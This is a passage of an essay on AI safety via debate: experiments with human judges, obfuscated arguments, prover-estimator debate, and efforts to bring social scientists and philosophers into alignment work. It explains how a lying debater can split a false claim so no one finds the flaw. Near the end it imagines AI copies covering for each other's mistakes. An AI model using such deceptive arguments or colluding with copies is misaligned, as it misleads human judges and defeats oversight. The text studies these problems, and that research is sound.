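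The team's remedy was cross-examination. Researchers could save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent could question that copy later. In this case, the opponent would ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy can't predict which objection will follow, so it can't choose the meaning that avoids it. If it says ice alone, the honest debater challenges the overflow. If it says ice and air, the honest debater challenges the increase. If it gives different answers when asked several times, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

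In theory, cross-examination extends debate from problems in PSPACE to those in NEXP, a class that includes PSPACE and probably much more. Human debaters can't be copied partway through a debate, so the team proposed replaying the debate from an earlier point whenever an answer was surprising, which relies on good faith. They also suggested bringing in a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. In 2025 UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* noted that more recent human experiments had left out cross-examination, and asked researchers to test whether its benefit could be replicated.

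### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described obfuscated arguments, a problem that cross-examination didn't solve. An obfuscated argument is false, but neither debater can tell where the mistake is. Debate relies on the honest side being able to find the opponent's mistake, as Bob could in the prime-counting example from 2018, where he could always tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted.

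The simplest version uses a little logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F, and picks some statement A that has an even chance of being true. The debater then asserts two things:

(1) A is true.
(2) If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false. The honest debater knows that one is false but has to guess which, and a wrong guess leads to a part of the argument with no mistake in it.

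The liar can then defend each assertion in the same way, with a new uncertain statement each time. Each round doubles the number of assertions, but still only one is false. After k rounds there are 2ᵏ assertions, so an honest debater who guesses at every split has a 1/2ᵏ chance of reaching the false one, or 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds.

Physics arguments are less tidy, but as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an argument like this for every physics question they had been studying. The debater chooses a relevant claim that an honest debater might also make, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, then repeats this with another claim.

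Telling judges to reject any long argument that they can't check in full doesn't solve the problem, because honest arguments are long too. Two that Barnes and Christiano drew up had around 30 points each before they were half finished. A liar can say that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as the honest debater says about a false one. To side with the honest debater on a single point, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Experts may also know from solving many similar problems that an approach is wrong, and that knowledge is hard to turn into an argument a layperson can check.

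The evidence came from a small circle of researchers, friends and contractors. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had done so systematically. But the result doesn't depend much on sample size. Barnes and Christiano were looking for a strategy that dishonest debaters could use, and a few working examples are enough to show that honesty doesn't always have the advantage. Those examples don't establish that AI systems would learn the strategy in training, which UK AISI still listed as an open question in May 2025.

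The same work touched on the essay's second question, how to tell good judges from bad ones. Workers recruited through Positly, another site for finding participants, often judged carelessly. The team therefore accepted only people who answered all five questions correctly on a short test of attention and critical reasoning and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This selects careful judges who don't already know the answer, but it doesn't show that they can see through a skilled liar.

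OpenAI's human debates did not become a long-running programme. Barnes and Christiano next wanted to find ways of trusting what a model has learned from data, and they thought theory or machine-learning experiments would suit this better than experiments on people. Barnes told Filan that by April 2021 Barnes was no longer working on debate and Christiano was starting a new research organisation.

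### Arguing over short stories

The NYU researchers ran more conventional experiments, with comparison groups and accuracy rates. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and questions with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The researchers paid 14 freelance writers to argue for one of the answers and support it with quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, so those assigned the wrong answer had a reason to make it convincing.

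The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers with 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some saw the story with the chosen quotations highlighted, and some saw the arguments as well. Workers were most accurate when they saw the highlighted quotations without the arguments. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of workers said they had mistrusted the arguments.

Part of the essay's fourth question is whether accuracy changes with practice. Workers' accuracy rose by about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, whether or not they had arguments to read. Parrish and colleagues thought the workers might simply have been getting used to the task.

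The two writers never answered each other, which may explain the result. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, also from 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired ten writers to add rebuttals. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers after a trial round, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% with arguments as well, and 72.2% with rebuttals added.

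The differences were not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that arguments made no difference. Judges could also decline to answer. When the pay rules encouraged declining unless they were at least 75% sure, judges gave a wrong answer about 13% of the time, with or without arguments.

A year later another NYU team got a much better result from the same kind of question. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues (2023) hired most of their debaters from the university's competitive debating team. The only parts of the story the judges could read were short quotations chosen by the debaters. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge talked to a single expert who argued for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the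 debates were about a third shorter.

### Why the results differ

The studies compared debate with different alternatives. In both of Parrish's studies, the comparison group already had the story and a set of well-chosen quotations, so the arguments had to add something to those. Michael's judges did not have the story, and the alternative to debate was an adviser who was wrong half the time. Debate can easily beat an unreliable adviser and still be no more useful than a few minutes with the source. Michael's comparison is more relevant to alignment, because developers need scalable oversight when the judge can't check the source unaided.

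The length of a debate may also matter, or at least whether the judge and debaters can interact. Parrish's judges read at most one argument and one rebuttal per side, written in advance, and could not ask about anything they hadn't understood. Irving and Askell's first trial debate between computer scientists went wrong for the same reason, because the honest debater never learned that the judge had misread the question. Michael's debaters could respond to each other and to the judge over several rounds.

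Michael and colleagues also compared their student debaters with less skilled AI debaters, and found that judges did better after debates between the students but worse after consultancies with them. Their analysis of the mistakes fits this result. Many errors in debates came from slips by the honest debater, which practice should reduce, while many in consultancies came from experts who hid important evidence, a problem that practice should make worse.

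If that pattern held as debaters improved further, it would be very good news for debate. But it comes from comparing students with language models, which differ in more than skill. Michael's judges were also experienced debaters who had spent years listening to arguments. They were closer to the essay's "superjudges", so the 84% is weak evidence of how well a person picked at random would do.

The other difference is whether the judge can check anything. In all the reading experiments the quotations were real, so a liar could mislead only by choosing them selectively or explaining them badly. Parrish's workers got more help from the quotations than from the arguments about them. A physics debate may depend on what "displacement" means, and no quotation will settle that for a judge who doesn't understand the idea. So Michael's result doesn't cancel out the failures at OpenAI. It probably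 applies to questions where the evidence is in a document and someone only has to point to it, which covers a good deal of useful work but not the hardest cases that debate was meant for.

### After the models learned to debate

By 2023 language models could argue well enough for Michael's team to use them as debaters alongside students, so researchers no longer needed people to debate. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* described the main line of work as "human-moderated AI-AI debate" and traced it to Irving, Askell and Barnes, among others. Researchers still didn't know how well people would judge the debates.

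Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on subjects where many judges already have a firm opinion. People judged factual claims about COVID-19 after two AI systems had argued over them, or after talking to a single AI adviser. Debate gave better results than the single adviser, and human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. This study comes closer to answering Irving and Askell's question about bias than the story experiments do, because people don't have strong feelings about the events of an unfamiliar fictional story.

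Rahman and colleagues also had language models act as judges. Without further instructions, the models did about as well as people (GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time). With human-like personas, they did significantly better than people. However, much has been written about COVID-19, so the models may have picked up the answers in training, which wouldn't help them judge questions that nobody has answered yet.

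Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) studied a kind of help other than debate, in which an AI assistant helped people check facts in AI-written answers. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Similarly, Parrish's workers had done best with quotations and no commentary. Bridgers and colleagues also found that people and an AI rater did better together than either did alone when the researchers combined their ratings according to the AI's confidence. These results bear on the essay's questions about format and teamwork, although Irving and Askell had pictured teams of people.

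Irving and Askell had warned that a better liar might always exist. Language models have improved a great deal since Michael's study, so a judge who handles a student debater well may not be able to handle a current model.

Debate may still work with more persuasive models, because both sides get the stronger arguer and, if Michael's pattern holds, that helps the judge. Persuasive models are most dangerous when a single system advises a person who can't check what it says, which is how most people use chatbots. But having an opponent doesn't remove the danger entirely. In the detective-story debates that Liu and colleagues ran in 2026, both sides had a capable language model, and rhetorical tricks still swayed human verdicts.

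Obfuscated arguments would also get past an opponent, however skilled. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to identify which is false. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

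In the logic example above, two rounds of splitting produce four assertions, one of which is false. The estimator can say that each is 75% likely to be true and that F is false. A prover who doesn't know where the mistake is can't show that any of those estimates is wrong, so the trick no longer works. But after ten rounds the honest estimate for each assertion is about 99.9%, which nobody can reliably tell from 100%. The method therefore needs honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion.

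Experiments would have to show whether real arguments are that stable. In August 2025 UK AISI described the method as untested and asked for trials with human participants. This repeated the essay's proposal from six years earlier, with people taking the place of machines because the machines might not yet be able to follow the rules.

### Who did the work

AI organisations and university machine-learning groups ran most of these studies. Ought was a research non-profit, Barnes and Christiano were at OpenAI, and the NYU researchers belonged to a group that studies language models. Parrish and colleagues presented their two papers at machine-learning workshops and conferences, where psychologists would be unlikely to see them.

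The researchers' own training was more mixed. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who co-wrote Ought's 2020 report, has a doctorate in cognitive science, and his co-author Owain Evans has one in philosophy. Long Ouyang, one of the four main researchers on the OpenAI debates, trained as a cognitive psychologist, and Parrish trained as a linguist. So people trained to study the mind or language did take part, but as members of AI teams. Ought also set up a board of ten outside academics, from universities including Stanford and Harvard, to review its experiments.

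It is harder to tell how much the 2019 appeal influenced this work. The OpenAI team named it as a starting point, but one of the appeal's two authors was on that team. Both of Parrish's papers cite Irving, Christiano and Amodei's 2018 paper on debate, but not the 2019 essay. Michael and colleagues thank Irving, Christiano and Barnes for comments on a draft. The idea of testing debate on people seems to have spread mainly through the alignment researchers who were already working on it.

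## Did social scientists join, and which kinds were wanted?

A few social scientists joined, mostly cognitive scientists who were already close to AI research. In 2019 OpenAI named seven fields it hoped to hear from, including economics and law, but few paid posts followed, and they suited a much smaller group. In 2022 Vael Gates, a cognitive scientist who matched that group almost exactly, advised most other social scientists to do something else. Other researchers thought AI engineers should seek more kinds of social science, including non-experimental kinds.

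### What OpenAI offered in 2019

On its web page for *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, OpenAI asked for people with experience in human cognition, behaviour and ethics who could also design rigorous experiments. It listed experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology as suitable backgrounds, and added neuroscience and law as neighbouring fields. Applicants didn't need to know machine learning, because people would play every part in the experiments. VentureBeat repeated the whole list in its news report.

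The job suited fewer people than the list of fields suggested. Someone had to find judges, choose questions, run debates and work out why the honest side had won or lost. Plenty of psychologists do similar work, and so do some economists and political scientists, but many in those last two fields have never run an experiment.

Social scientists could also take part in discussions with OpenAI. Several of its researchers had helped to organise a workshop led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, which hosts scholars from across the social sciences. Cuéllar was a judge and legal scholar and Levi a political scientist, so the discussions could draw on much more of social science than the experiments needed. In February 2019 the OpenAI researchers said they were still meeting regularly to discuss social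 science and alignment.

Those meetings had no obvious effect on the experiments. When Barnes and colleagues wrote up OpenAI's human debates from the second half of 2019, they thanked 13 people by name. Most were AI researchers or contractors who had taken part in the debates, and none were the workshop's three leaders. This is only weak evidence that the meetings had no effect, since they could have changed the team's concerns without being credited. But Barnes and colleagues would probably have thanked the Stanford group by name if it had helped design the debates.

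### Who did the work

The search for good debate judges started as a side project for Askell, a philosopher at OpenAI. Her profile in Future of Life Institute's *BAGI bios* (2019) dates from January 2019, a month before the essay came out. According to the profile, she had recently finished a doctorate on infinite ethics (how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of good or bad) and was working on AI policy. She had also been looking into how to identify and train good judges for debates. So OpenAI did need more people for this work when it advertised for full-time experimenters.

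It is less clear that social scientists filled it. Of the four main researchers on the debates that followed, only Long Ouyang seems to have trained in one of the fields OpenAI had listed. Irving's doctorate was in computational physics. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he had hired Barnes, who ran the experiments. In *Elizabeth Barnes*, a Future of Life Institute profile from just before she started at OpenAI, Barnes gave her field as AI safety.

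Ouyang's route into AI probably didn't depend on the essay either. Stanford CoCoLab, a laboratory that studies the mind with computer models, lists a Long Ouyang, almost certainly the same person, among its former graduate students and postdocs. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of Ought, is on the same list, so two of the few cognitive scientists behind the early experiments apparently came from one laboratory. Another of its psychology students went on to work on machine learning for Siri, Apple's voice assistant. People with this training were already moving into technology companies.

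The work at OpenAI lasted at most a little over two years, from the essay in February 2019 to April 2021, by which time Barnes and Christiano had both moved on. That is less than the three years that count as sustained work. Barnes later founded METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and continued running experiments with models rather than judges as the subjects.

### Where Irving went next

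Some of the demand for experimenters moved with Irving from OpenAI to DeepMind where, as he mentions in *Why I joined AISI*, he led the Scalable Alignment Team. In 2022 DeepMind was hiring one person to help with experiments on people. Google DeepMind researchers later published the 2024 study in which people checked facts with the help of an AI assistant, so research on human judgement continued there.

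Irving moved further from it when he left DeepMind in December 2023 for UK AISI, where he started the following April. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he writes that he thought of this as giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. At first, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Later he spent about 20% of his time on alignment and the rest on a wide range of the institute's other research.

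In August 2025, though, Irving appealed to cognitive scientists again. He posted a list of cognitive science research areas for the Alignment Project, UK AISI's grant fund, according to his page on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors alignment forums. The 2019 appeal had offered a job at an AI company, whereas a grant lets a psychologist stay at a university.

Irving had also changed his mind about where safety research could happen. When he left DeepMind, he believed most of the work he would have wanted to do fitted better inside AI companies, which have the newest models. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take" and says there is far more room for independent research than he had realised. He wasn't writing about social science in particular, but the point applies especially well there, because a psychologist testing whether people can judge a debate needs willing participants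 much more than access to an unreleased model.

In 2026 Irving left the institute for family reasons and co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning AI systems much more capable than people. He told 80,000 Hours that it would begin with six areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas (the characters a model can take on), agent foundations (the mathematics of idealised decision-makers) and philosophy. Social science isn't on the list, but experiments on judges could come under scalable oversight, and Irving invited people to suggest other areas. He said the alignment team at UK AISI had bet on building up the field, while Resolution would bet more heavily on having AI systems do research.

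Irving still gives experiments on people credit. He told the interviewer that researchers discovered obfuscated arguments, false arguments in which neither debater can locate the mistake, through OpenAI's human debates. He also said the problem is easy to describe in a theoretical model. Complexity theorists could then use such a description to look for a remedy without running any debates, as the inventors of prover-estimator debate did. The experiments therefore created more work for theorists, who were better placed to solve the problem, than for psychologists.

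### Gates's advice to social scientists

Gates tried to recruit social scientists before advising most of them to consider other work. Gates posted *Seeking social science students / collaborators interested in AI existential risks* by October 2021, worked with some students that autumn, and tried to compile a list of research questions for them, which was surprisingly hard. On 20 July 2022 Gates posted some conclusions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, whose full title also recommends several other kinds of work.

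The post addresses social scientists and neuroscientists whose main aim is to reduce the risks of AI. Gates read the 2019 essay as describing one new kind of job, for people with roughly a PhD who had run many experiments on people and could work alongside machine-learning researchers. They would need to program and analyse data regularly, and preferably know how machine-learning researchers think. An economist with a master's degree and no programming experience would not find such a job. Gates thought many of the post's intended readers had misunderstood the essay, taking its title to mean that AI safety needed social scientists of every kind and at every level.

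Gates guessed that there were between zero and two openings a year. At that rate, employers would have advertised at most seven between the essay and the post. OpenAI and Ought had both been hiring for similar work in 2019. In 2022 Gates knew of only one job, at DeepMind, and it had reportedly stopped taking applications. An applicant told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research on people.

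Gates was unusually well placed to judge this, since Gates had a doctorate in computational cognitive science, had run an experiment with thousands of participants, and had worked with computer scientists at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Still, the figure is one job-seeker's estimate, and Gates put a question mark after it.

The post's description of the 2022 job market is fairly convincing, but its reading of the essay is less so. People had good reason to take the appeal broadly, given the title Irving and Askell chose, their statement that nobody would need a background in machine learning, and the seven fields listed on OpenAI's page. Gates called the title much pithier than an accurate one would have been.

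Timing probably explains part of the difference. By 2022 language models were good enough to include in the experiments, so an employer would prefer someone who could work with them. But the post shows that anyone who believed the essay and trained only in experimental design could have been turned away three years later for not knowing enough about neural networks.

Gates also had a more personal objection, which was that the experiments didn't sound like fun. They would copy the design of an AI experiment as closely as possible, with people in place of the machines, whereas Gates had gone into psychology to understand how people work. This could be a serious problem for recruitment, because Irving and Askell wanted people who were good at studying human beings, and such people may well prefer questions about human beings to questions about a training method. Salaries and grants can only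 partly solve this, since a good experimental psychologist has other ways to earn a living.

### What Gates recommended instead

Gates's first recommendation was that anyone able to do technical safety research should do it directly. This group consisted of mathematically inclined people who could contribute to theory and social scientists who already worked with computer scientists. Gates was less keen on looking for theorists in social science than the founders of PIBBSS, the fellowship for researchers from other disciplines, because recruiting from mathematics looked simpler. Gates would have been more persuaded if the best alignment researchers had more often come from social science, or if people whose main interests lay elsewhere had seemed likely to do better work on the central problems.

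Gates wrote in a footnote that mathematicians, physicists, and perhaps philosophers and theoretical economists could work on AI safety without any background in AI. Gates expected everyone else to need retraining, including most neuroscientists, but thought computational neuroscientists often had the right skills already. One commenter had spoken to about a dozen neuroscientists from the effective altruism movement who didn't focus on machine learning, and had become pessimistic that their research would be useful for alignment.

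Gates's next suggestion was meta-research, meaning research about the people who work on AI, such as surveys of when they expect particular advances. It uses a social scientist's training more directly. Gates estimated that between 5 and 20 excellent people were doing it but doubted that it could take many more. Surveys are most useful when the people running them know how they will use the answers, and AI researchers don't want to keep filling in questionnaires.

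The remaining options were AI governance and policy, running organisations, support work such as coaching, and community building, which means recruiting and helping other people to work on AI safety. Gates liked community building best. It could take a lot of people, and Gates thought an average person could achieve more there than in research, where success often depends on being exceptional. But somebody at the end of the chain had to do the safety work, or community building would resemble a pyramid scheme.

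Gates, one of the people best qualified for the job in the 2019 appeal, followed this advice. After a postdoc at Stanford, Gates founded Arkose, a non-profit that helps machine-learning researchers and engineers move into AI safety, and later became head of content at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

### Where readers disagreed

Gates asked for criticism and printed some of it in the post. The objection Gates liked best came from a reviewer called TJ, who thought the post confused the number of secure jobs with the real demand for the work. TJ's point was that AI safety might need a hundred excellent social scientists even if nobody was willing to pay them. Three other reviewers had made similar points. Gates accepted that the post was about jobs available at the time, but argued that young people had to plan around those jobs.

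Other reviewers thought Gates was underrating meta-research. They argued that the number of positions might grow with the field, that a few academics working on a subject make it more respectable so that others can join them, and that a field may need many ordinary researchers to try the work before it finds its best ones. The last argument is plausible, but this process would be hard on the people who try and don't succeed, and Gates was writing for them.

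In the comments, one reader agreed that most social scientists with doctorates should look outside safety research, but thought the top 10% or so should try it. They imagined AI safety taking in 5,000 or more social scientists over the next 30 years, including those in government and companies. That is about 170 a year, over 80 times the upper end of Gates's estimate. The two figures are compatible because Gates was estimating advertised jobs for a single kind of experiment, while the reader was imagining everything a much larger field might one day need.

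A commenter called levin objected to Gates's remark that people who went into governance wouldn't get to use their background. Levin argued that economists, historians and anthropologists could all help with open questions there. Gates asked for examples in which the training mattered more than general ability. Levin gave one, saying that an economist could much more quickly answer a question about how the supply of researchers affects technological progress at large companies. But levin conceded that general skills were probably more important overall, and had become less enthusiastic about people getting doctorates in these fields.

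The strongest counterexample came from a commenter with a background in computing and law who had worked on AI safety projects for the British government. The commenter said that the teams usually included a few sociologists, who had been "massively useful", but that such work was hard to find without contacts and some of it was confidential. If so, Gates may have undercounted sociologists, because a count based on public advertisements and acquaintances at AI companies would miss those who advise a ministry.

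A researcher also used the comments to advertise jobs at a psychology laboratory, which was hiring research assistants and postdocs to study errors of judgement that might matter for AI policy and alignment. Gates endorsed the idea. The work was paid and close to the applicants' home discipline, though it had little to do with judging debates.

### Calls for a wider social science

Gates thought people had read the 2019 appeal too broadly, but other researchers were calling for something broader still. In *AI's social sciences deficit*, a two-page comment in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Sloane and Moss (2019) called on AI engineers to draw on a wide range of social sciences. They included those that use qualitative methods, such as long interviews and ethnography, in which a researcher spends time among the people being studied. They cited Irving and Askell's essay, along with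 books on how automated systems treat poor people and how search engines reinforce racism. They wanted to make technology less harmful and bring about positive social change.

A psychologist and a qualitative researcher would approach the malpractice example, with its paid rater and two well-written replies, differently. In the research Irving and Askell wanted, the psychologist would measure how often raters choose the correct reply and test whether a debate helps. The qualitative researcher might sit with the raters, ask why they preferred the confident reply, and find out that the company pays them per reply. The researcher might also talk to patients who had acted on a chatbot's advice, and ask who had decided that raters without medical training should do this job.

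Hanna Wallach and colleagues later called for social scientists to help with a different task, evaluating AI systems, which they regard as a problem of social-science measurement. Social scientists often measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or how democratic a country is. They decide what the concept covers, design questions or tests for it, and check that the scores reflect it. Someone with this training who had to measure a chatbot's honesty would first ask whether honesty includes admitting doubt, then check that the test didn't give high marks to a chatbot that simply refused to answer. This work would suit people who design questionnaires and indices, including those who have never run a debate.

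Irving and Askell's defenders have a good reply to both calls. The 2019 essay was about whether people can pick out the honest side in a debate, and researchers can settle that only by comparing people's choices with known answers. Raters' explanations of their choices don't show how often they choose correctly. A narrow request is also easier to act on. The essay gave psychologists seven questions to start from, while an engineer told to draw on the whole of social science must first work out whom to consult.

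But the experiments give the critics some support. OpenAI's team learned most after it gave up statistical comparisons and began to study failed debates one at a time. Barnes and colleagues even made it a goal that experimenters and participants should feel that dishonesty was at a fundamental disadvantage. Ought also learned more from the claims its judges got wrong than from their accuracy. Qualitative researchers are trained to study a small number of cases closely, so they might have helped, although it is hard to say how much, since OpenAI's team found the important problems anyway.

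The calls also came from different research communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Researchers in AI ethics had long dealt with injustice and harms that already exist, while those in AI safety mostly tried to anticipate risks from more capable systems. Sloane and Moss's concerns are closer to AI ethics, and Irving and Askell's essay belongs to AI safety. The two literatures overlapped on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

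Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say the two communities can attack each other, avoid the subject, work side by side without engaging, or look for problems they share. Defenders of the 2019 appeal could accept working side by side, with one group handling fairness and the other alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this leaves some issues unaddressed by either group and leads each to rediscover what the other already knows. Raters' pay and working conditions could easily be neglected this way, because they are a question of fairness and also affect the quality of human feedback.

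The comparison takes its ethics papers from just two conferences and uses only titles and abstracts. It can show that the two groups write about different subjects, but not whether an alignment team would have welcomed a sociologist who approached it.

### The 2026 call to cognitive scientists

Seven years after the essay, cognitive scientists appealed to their own colleagues. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues proposed a half-day workshop for the 2026 conference of the Cognitive Science Society. They described it as "a call to arms" and argued that cognitive scientists had studied questions about values and judgement for decades but had played only a limited role in how companies develop the most advanced AI systems.

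The evidence for this claim, which reads like a verdict on the 2019 appeal, is thin. Voudouris and colleagues cite three works, from 2017, 2019 and 2023. The 2019 one is Irving and Askell's essay, which asked for help and so can't show whether it came. The organisers also wanted people to attend, which gave them a reason to stress how much remained to be done. Still, they were well placed to know, as two of the five worked at UK AISI.

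Two of the workshop's four questions will be familiar from the 2019 essay. One was how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones (scalable oversight), and the other was what human feedback measures. Voudouris and colleagues pointed out that an irrelevant third option can change which of two things people prefer, and that people often stop looking once they find an answer that is good enough. Psychologists know a lot about such effects, but researchers have rarely studied them in people rating long pieces of writing, as chatbot raters do.

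The other two questions went further than Irving and Askell, who had defined the right answer as what a person would say in reflective equilibrium. Voudouris and colleagues asked what an AI system should aim for if people's values depend on context, differ between cultures and change over time. They noted that in ordinary life people have to decide what is right without being able to find out what everyone would agree to. Sydney Levine of New York University was due to speak on one response, resource-rational contractualism. Contractualists hold that an action is right if the people it affects could agree to it. Working that out takes time and effort, so people often use shortcuts such as simple rules, and an AI system might do the same.

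The last question was how talking to AI systems changes people's values, and what alignment researchers should do about it. Debate experiments mostly assume that the judge doesn't change, except through training. If chatbots change what their users care about, a model trained on those users' preferences is also changing the preferences it is trained to satisfy. A historian or an anthropologist might contribute as much to this question as an experimental psychologist.

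Voudouris and colleagues made their invitation correspondingly wide, hoping to attract linguists, anthropologists and philosophers as well as psychologists and people who build computer models of the mind. But the six planned speakers were closer to the group Gates had described. Most were known for computational work, and they included Noah Goodman of Stanford, whose laboratory trained Stuhlmüller and, apparently, Ouyang. Talks were to take up two and a half of the four hours, and small groups would spend 30 minutes discussing which experiments the field needed most.

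*The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026), a workshop proposal published in the proceedings of cognitive scientists' main conference, put alignment in front of the discipline. It shows that the appeal had reached people in the field who were willing to repeat it, which Irving and Askell could not have said in 2019. It doesn't show how many cognitive scientists took up alignment afterwards.

The essay's citations suggest that people have used it more to argue for involving other disciplines than to plan research. Sloane and Moss cited it in a call for more social science, and Voudouris and colleagues cited it in a call for more cognitive science. Parrish's two studies were much closer to the experiments the essay proposed, but didn't cite it. These examples are too few to establish a pattern, though, and OpenAI's own team did credit the essay.

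The appeal led to sustained work in cognitive science, if members of AI teams count. People trained in the field were running relevant experiments in 2019 and were still organising around the subject in 2026. The evidence is much weaker for political science and social psychology, which OpenAI had also named. Researchers in those fields may well have studied AI in that time, but judging by the published debate experiments, they did not study the questions in the essay.

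Jobs for behavioural scientists at AI companies aren't necessarily alignment jobs, either. OpenAI has advertised a research post studying its own staff, for which it preferred people with advanced degrees in fields such as organisational psychology and behavioural economics. The post most like the one OpenAI offered in 2019 is in government, where Konstantinos Voudouris, the workshop's lead organiser, is a cognitive scientist on UK AISI's alignment team.

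## What came of the problem lists written for philosophers?

An appeal to philosophers came in August 2019, six months after the one to social scientists, when Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on decision theory, posted a list of philosophical problems in alignment. Six years later, Wei Dai knew of no concrete follow-up. Philosophers did start working on alignment in that time, but often on problems that weren't on the list. A fellowship paid for some of their work, and AI companies paid for much of the rest.

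### Wei Dai's list

MacAskill (2019), an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, took questions from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in *Ask Me Anything!* Wei Dai asked why so few professional philosophers did technical alignment research. Wei Dai could think of only one doctoral student, plus Nick Bostrom, who occasionally published something relevant. Later the same day, Wei Dai suggested that philosophers might not know about the problems they could work on, and listed some. The list soon moved to the Alignment Forum as *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019).

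Some of the list's questions are about ethics, such as how the benefits of advanced AI should be shared, whether people in other times and places have a claim to any of them, and how an AI system should combine the preferences of its different users. Others are about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Wei Dai wanted philosophers to read alignment proposals and point out the metaethical assumptions their authors hadn't noticed making, and called this "metaethical policing".

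The most unusual questions are about philosophy itself. Wei Dai asked what makes philosophical reasoning correct, and how anyone could specify it to a machine. Dai worried that AI would speed up other kinds of intellectual progress more than philosophical progress, leaving people with enormous power and no better idea of how to use it.

The first heading is decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Suppose two companies use copies of the same AI system. The copies can't communicate, and each must either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

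Causal decision theorists recommend the act that will bring about the best results. They recommend defecting here, because neither copy can affect what the other does and defecting earns one point more either way. Evidential decision theorists recommend the act that would be the best news. They recommend cooperating, because two identical programs in identical situations will almost certainly make the same choice, so a copy that cooperates can expect 3 points and a copy that defects can expect 1.

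Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades. Wei Dai thinks they have mostly asked which theory fits our intuitions about how humans should decide. In the thread with MacAskill, Wei Dai proposed asking instead what would happen if an AI system followed a given theory, and whether we would like the result. The answer could depend on the use. Cooperation between the copies is welcome if the companies are trading, but if one copy's job is to report the other's mistakes, the same reasoning might lead them to cover for each other.

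### The first objections

MacAskill's reply was friendly but not very encouraging. He said there weren't many philosophers, most already had research projects, and those in effective altruism tended to find other subjects a better fit. They might also feel that they needed a year of machine learning before they could contribute. He added that quite a few items on the list were already mainstream topics, including decision theory, infinite ethics and fair distribution. He was co-writing a paper on causal and evidential decision theory at the time. He most wanted to see more of the metaethical policing.

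On the Alignment Forum, Richard Ngo agreed that philosophers could help, but Ngo's list of tasks for them was "almost entirely disjoint" from Wei Dai's. Ngo wanted them to work out what it means for a system to be an agent with goals, to set out as rigorously as possible the arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, and to examine the assumption, on which debate depends, that people can break hard thinking into small steps.

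Wei Dai pointed out that the second of these would cover several items on the original list, and Ngo conceded this. They still disagreed about agency. Economists usually treat a rational agent as one with a utility function, meaning it scores every possible outcome and picks the option with the best expected score. Wei Dai thought this definition was attractive in theory and very useful in practice. Ngo thought it gave little insight into real systems and that philosophers were best placed to find something better. In October Ngo posted the broader list of 30 questions, *Technical AGI safety research outside AI*.

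In this exchange, two people who knew alignment well agreed that philosophers were needed, but had very different ideas about what for. A philosopher thinking of switching to alignment would not have found that reassuring.

Another reader complained that philosophers had effectively finished with many of the questions on the list. This reader thought most naturalist philosophers had already concluded that no argument could show one ethical theory to be correct, and that asking them to keep digging would produce "sad miners". The reader said the same of metaphilosophy and the nature of normativity (what it is for something to be right or required), along with fair distribution if treated as philosophy. The reader was more hopeful about decision theory, where a general solution was unlikely but valuable partial results were possible.

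The complaint is too sweeping. Plenty of philosophers would deny that ethics is closed, and a theory of fair shares can be useful without being provably correct. But the reader was right that the list didn't show what a partial answer would look like. A philosopher could finish metaethical policing in a few months, by taking one proposal and writing down what it assumes, but couldn't settle "What is the nature of philosophy?" in that time.

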